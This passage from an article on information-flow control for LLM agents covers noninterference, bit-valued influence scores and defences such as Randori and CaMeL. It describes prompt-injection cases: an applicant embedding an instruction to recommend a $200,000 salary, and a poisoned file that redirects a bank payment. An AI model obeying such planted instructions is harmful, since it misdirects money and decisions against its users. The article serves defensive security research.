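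A limit on the number of possibilities works for something like a job category, but not for an account number, which has too many possible values to list.

For secrets, Costa and colleagues also prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It rules out copying secret data into public places, directly or through calculations, but doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an assistant that books interviews only for applicants with no medical note could satisfy explicit secrecy because the bookings contain no medical data, but anyone who knew the rule could still infer who had a note.

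They chose this property because full noninterference would, in effect, stop an agent from writing anything public after it had read anything secret. The compromise is reasonable for preventing an agent from emailing out a file, but it poorly suits the medical note, where the decision itself can reveal the secret.

### Influence in bits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that if a model's output always takes the labels of its whole context, labels accumulate until every piece of data has all of them and they no longer help decide anything. It suggests replacing the labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each input. A policy could then ignore a harmless email that barely affected a payment, but still block a payment that an email determined.

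Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, propose a way to calculate such estimates. Before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method considers small random changes to the embeddings of one span and asks how much an observer could learn about those changes from the model's next token. For a span $s$, the score is

$$G(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + \tau\lambda_i),$$

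where $\tau$ sets the size of the random changes and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in direction $i$. If the output doesn't respond at all, every $\lambda_i$ is zero and so is the score.

The main example is also a job application. The company requires five years of experience with Python and machine learning. The applicant has far less, but has added an instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The instruction scores 82 bits, the company's criteria 27, and the remaining text 16. These scores depend on the chosen size of the changes, so they are more useful for comparing spans than for measuring how much information someone could extract.

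Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that the score doesn't underestimate the true flow of information as the changes become very small. This guarantee covers only tiny changes to one prompt, so a low score doesn't establish noninterference. Swapping "epilepsy" for "a broken leg" is a large change, and a model could ignore tiny changes to the word but still treat the two applicants differently.

Their system approximates the score, uses it to pick out suspicious text, and can pass that text to another model for the final decision. With this help, the small model Qwen 3 8B detected violations at least as well as GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, at about an eightieth of the cost. The scores also transferred well between models, so a company could estimate a span's influence on a large commercial model by running a small open one.

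*Sightline* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating which inputs flow into a tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels in almost all cases involving an attack, and no attack got past a policy that required trusted data.

Such estimates could make labels much more practical for everyday tasks. But a system that drops labels based on an estimate no longer has a proof that covers every input, and an attacker may look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

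### Randori on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where an agent manages a simulated account. They paired each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran every pair three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
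| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | Not reported | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | Not reported | 37.5% |

Randori, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks. The comparison used only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, and either system's true completion rate could be moderately higher.

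The comparison is less even when CaMeL's checks are turned on. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and lets the model endorse data in its plan, which accounts for part of its advantage. Some tasks require such endorsement. For example, an agent can't pay a bill described in a file if it may never act on the file's contents.

Only two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment, and the agent made that payment. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack, but it would also have blocked a legitimate bill.

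Labels can't distinguish the honest bill from the false one, because both come from the same untrusted file, which the user has asked the agent to follow. The agent would need other evidence, such as a list of known payees or confirmation from the user. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's own tests, and the developers considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

The low number of successes is weaker evidence for the label checks than it seems. In 873 of the 1,296 runs, the user's task did not call for a plan that the attack could exploit. An agent that only summarises transactions, for instance, has no payment step to redirect. The two successes came from the other 423 runs, a rate of about 0.5%. Even with its checks off, CaMeL running GPT-5.2 resisted all 141 attacks of this more serious kind.

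CaMeL without checks failed in two runs that should have been easy. The user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and its planner wrote a program that could read any instruction from the file and call the matching tool. The planner wrote the whole program before seeing the file, as the design requires, but the file's contents still determined which tools the program called. Writing the plan first is therefore not enough if the plan is to follow whatever instructions the data contains.

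### The theorem's assumptions

The developer has to label the data correctly, because LLMbda treats unlabelled values as trusted and public. Without a label, the medical note would be unprotected. Even correct labels protect only the data they cover. If the note is secret but the work history is public, the manager can still see a ten-month gap and guess the reason. Noninterference guarantees only that changing the note, with the rest of the application fixed, won't change what she sees.

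The checks also have to be in the right places. In another of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sends a meeting reminder to an address taken from an untrusted email. The email tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient. The theorem therefore guarantees that an attacker can't rewrite the reminder, but the attacker might be able to redirect it. Girrens and Wang point out that systems with a separate policy for each tool are only as secure as those policies are correct and complete.

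Tracking has to cover everything that carries information. LLMbda assumes that all data sources are part of the program, and its tests simulated a bank inside the program. A real bank or email server could keep a copy of a secret and return it later without a label. The theorem also assumes that the model's replies depend only on the current conversation. If the model's provider gave it a memory of earlier conversations, clearing the conversation in LLMbda wouldn't clear that memory. The theorem covers only the result of a run, so an observer could still learn something from how long the run took.

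Each exception has to release or trust only what the company intended. Without endorsement, even a model that an attacker fully controlled could do nothing that the tools' checks forbid. But a careless plan can use endorsement to mark an attacker's account number as trusted, and the theorem does not prevent this. Garby and colleagues reduce the risk by having the model choose what to endorse before it sees any real data, and they suggest checking plans automatically before they run.

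The theorem also does not cover what the model learned in training, because it compares one model's outputs on two contexts, and the weights are the same in both. Suppose an applicant is a well-known founder whose epilepsy was reported in the press. The model's weights may link the founder's name to the illness, and the model may reject the applicant because of it. Changing or deleting the medical note would not change the answer, so the assistant would satisfy noninterference with respect to the note even though the illness had decided the outcome.
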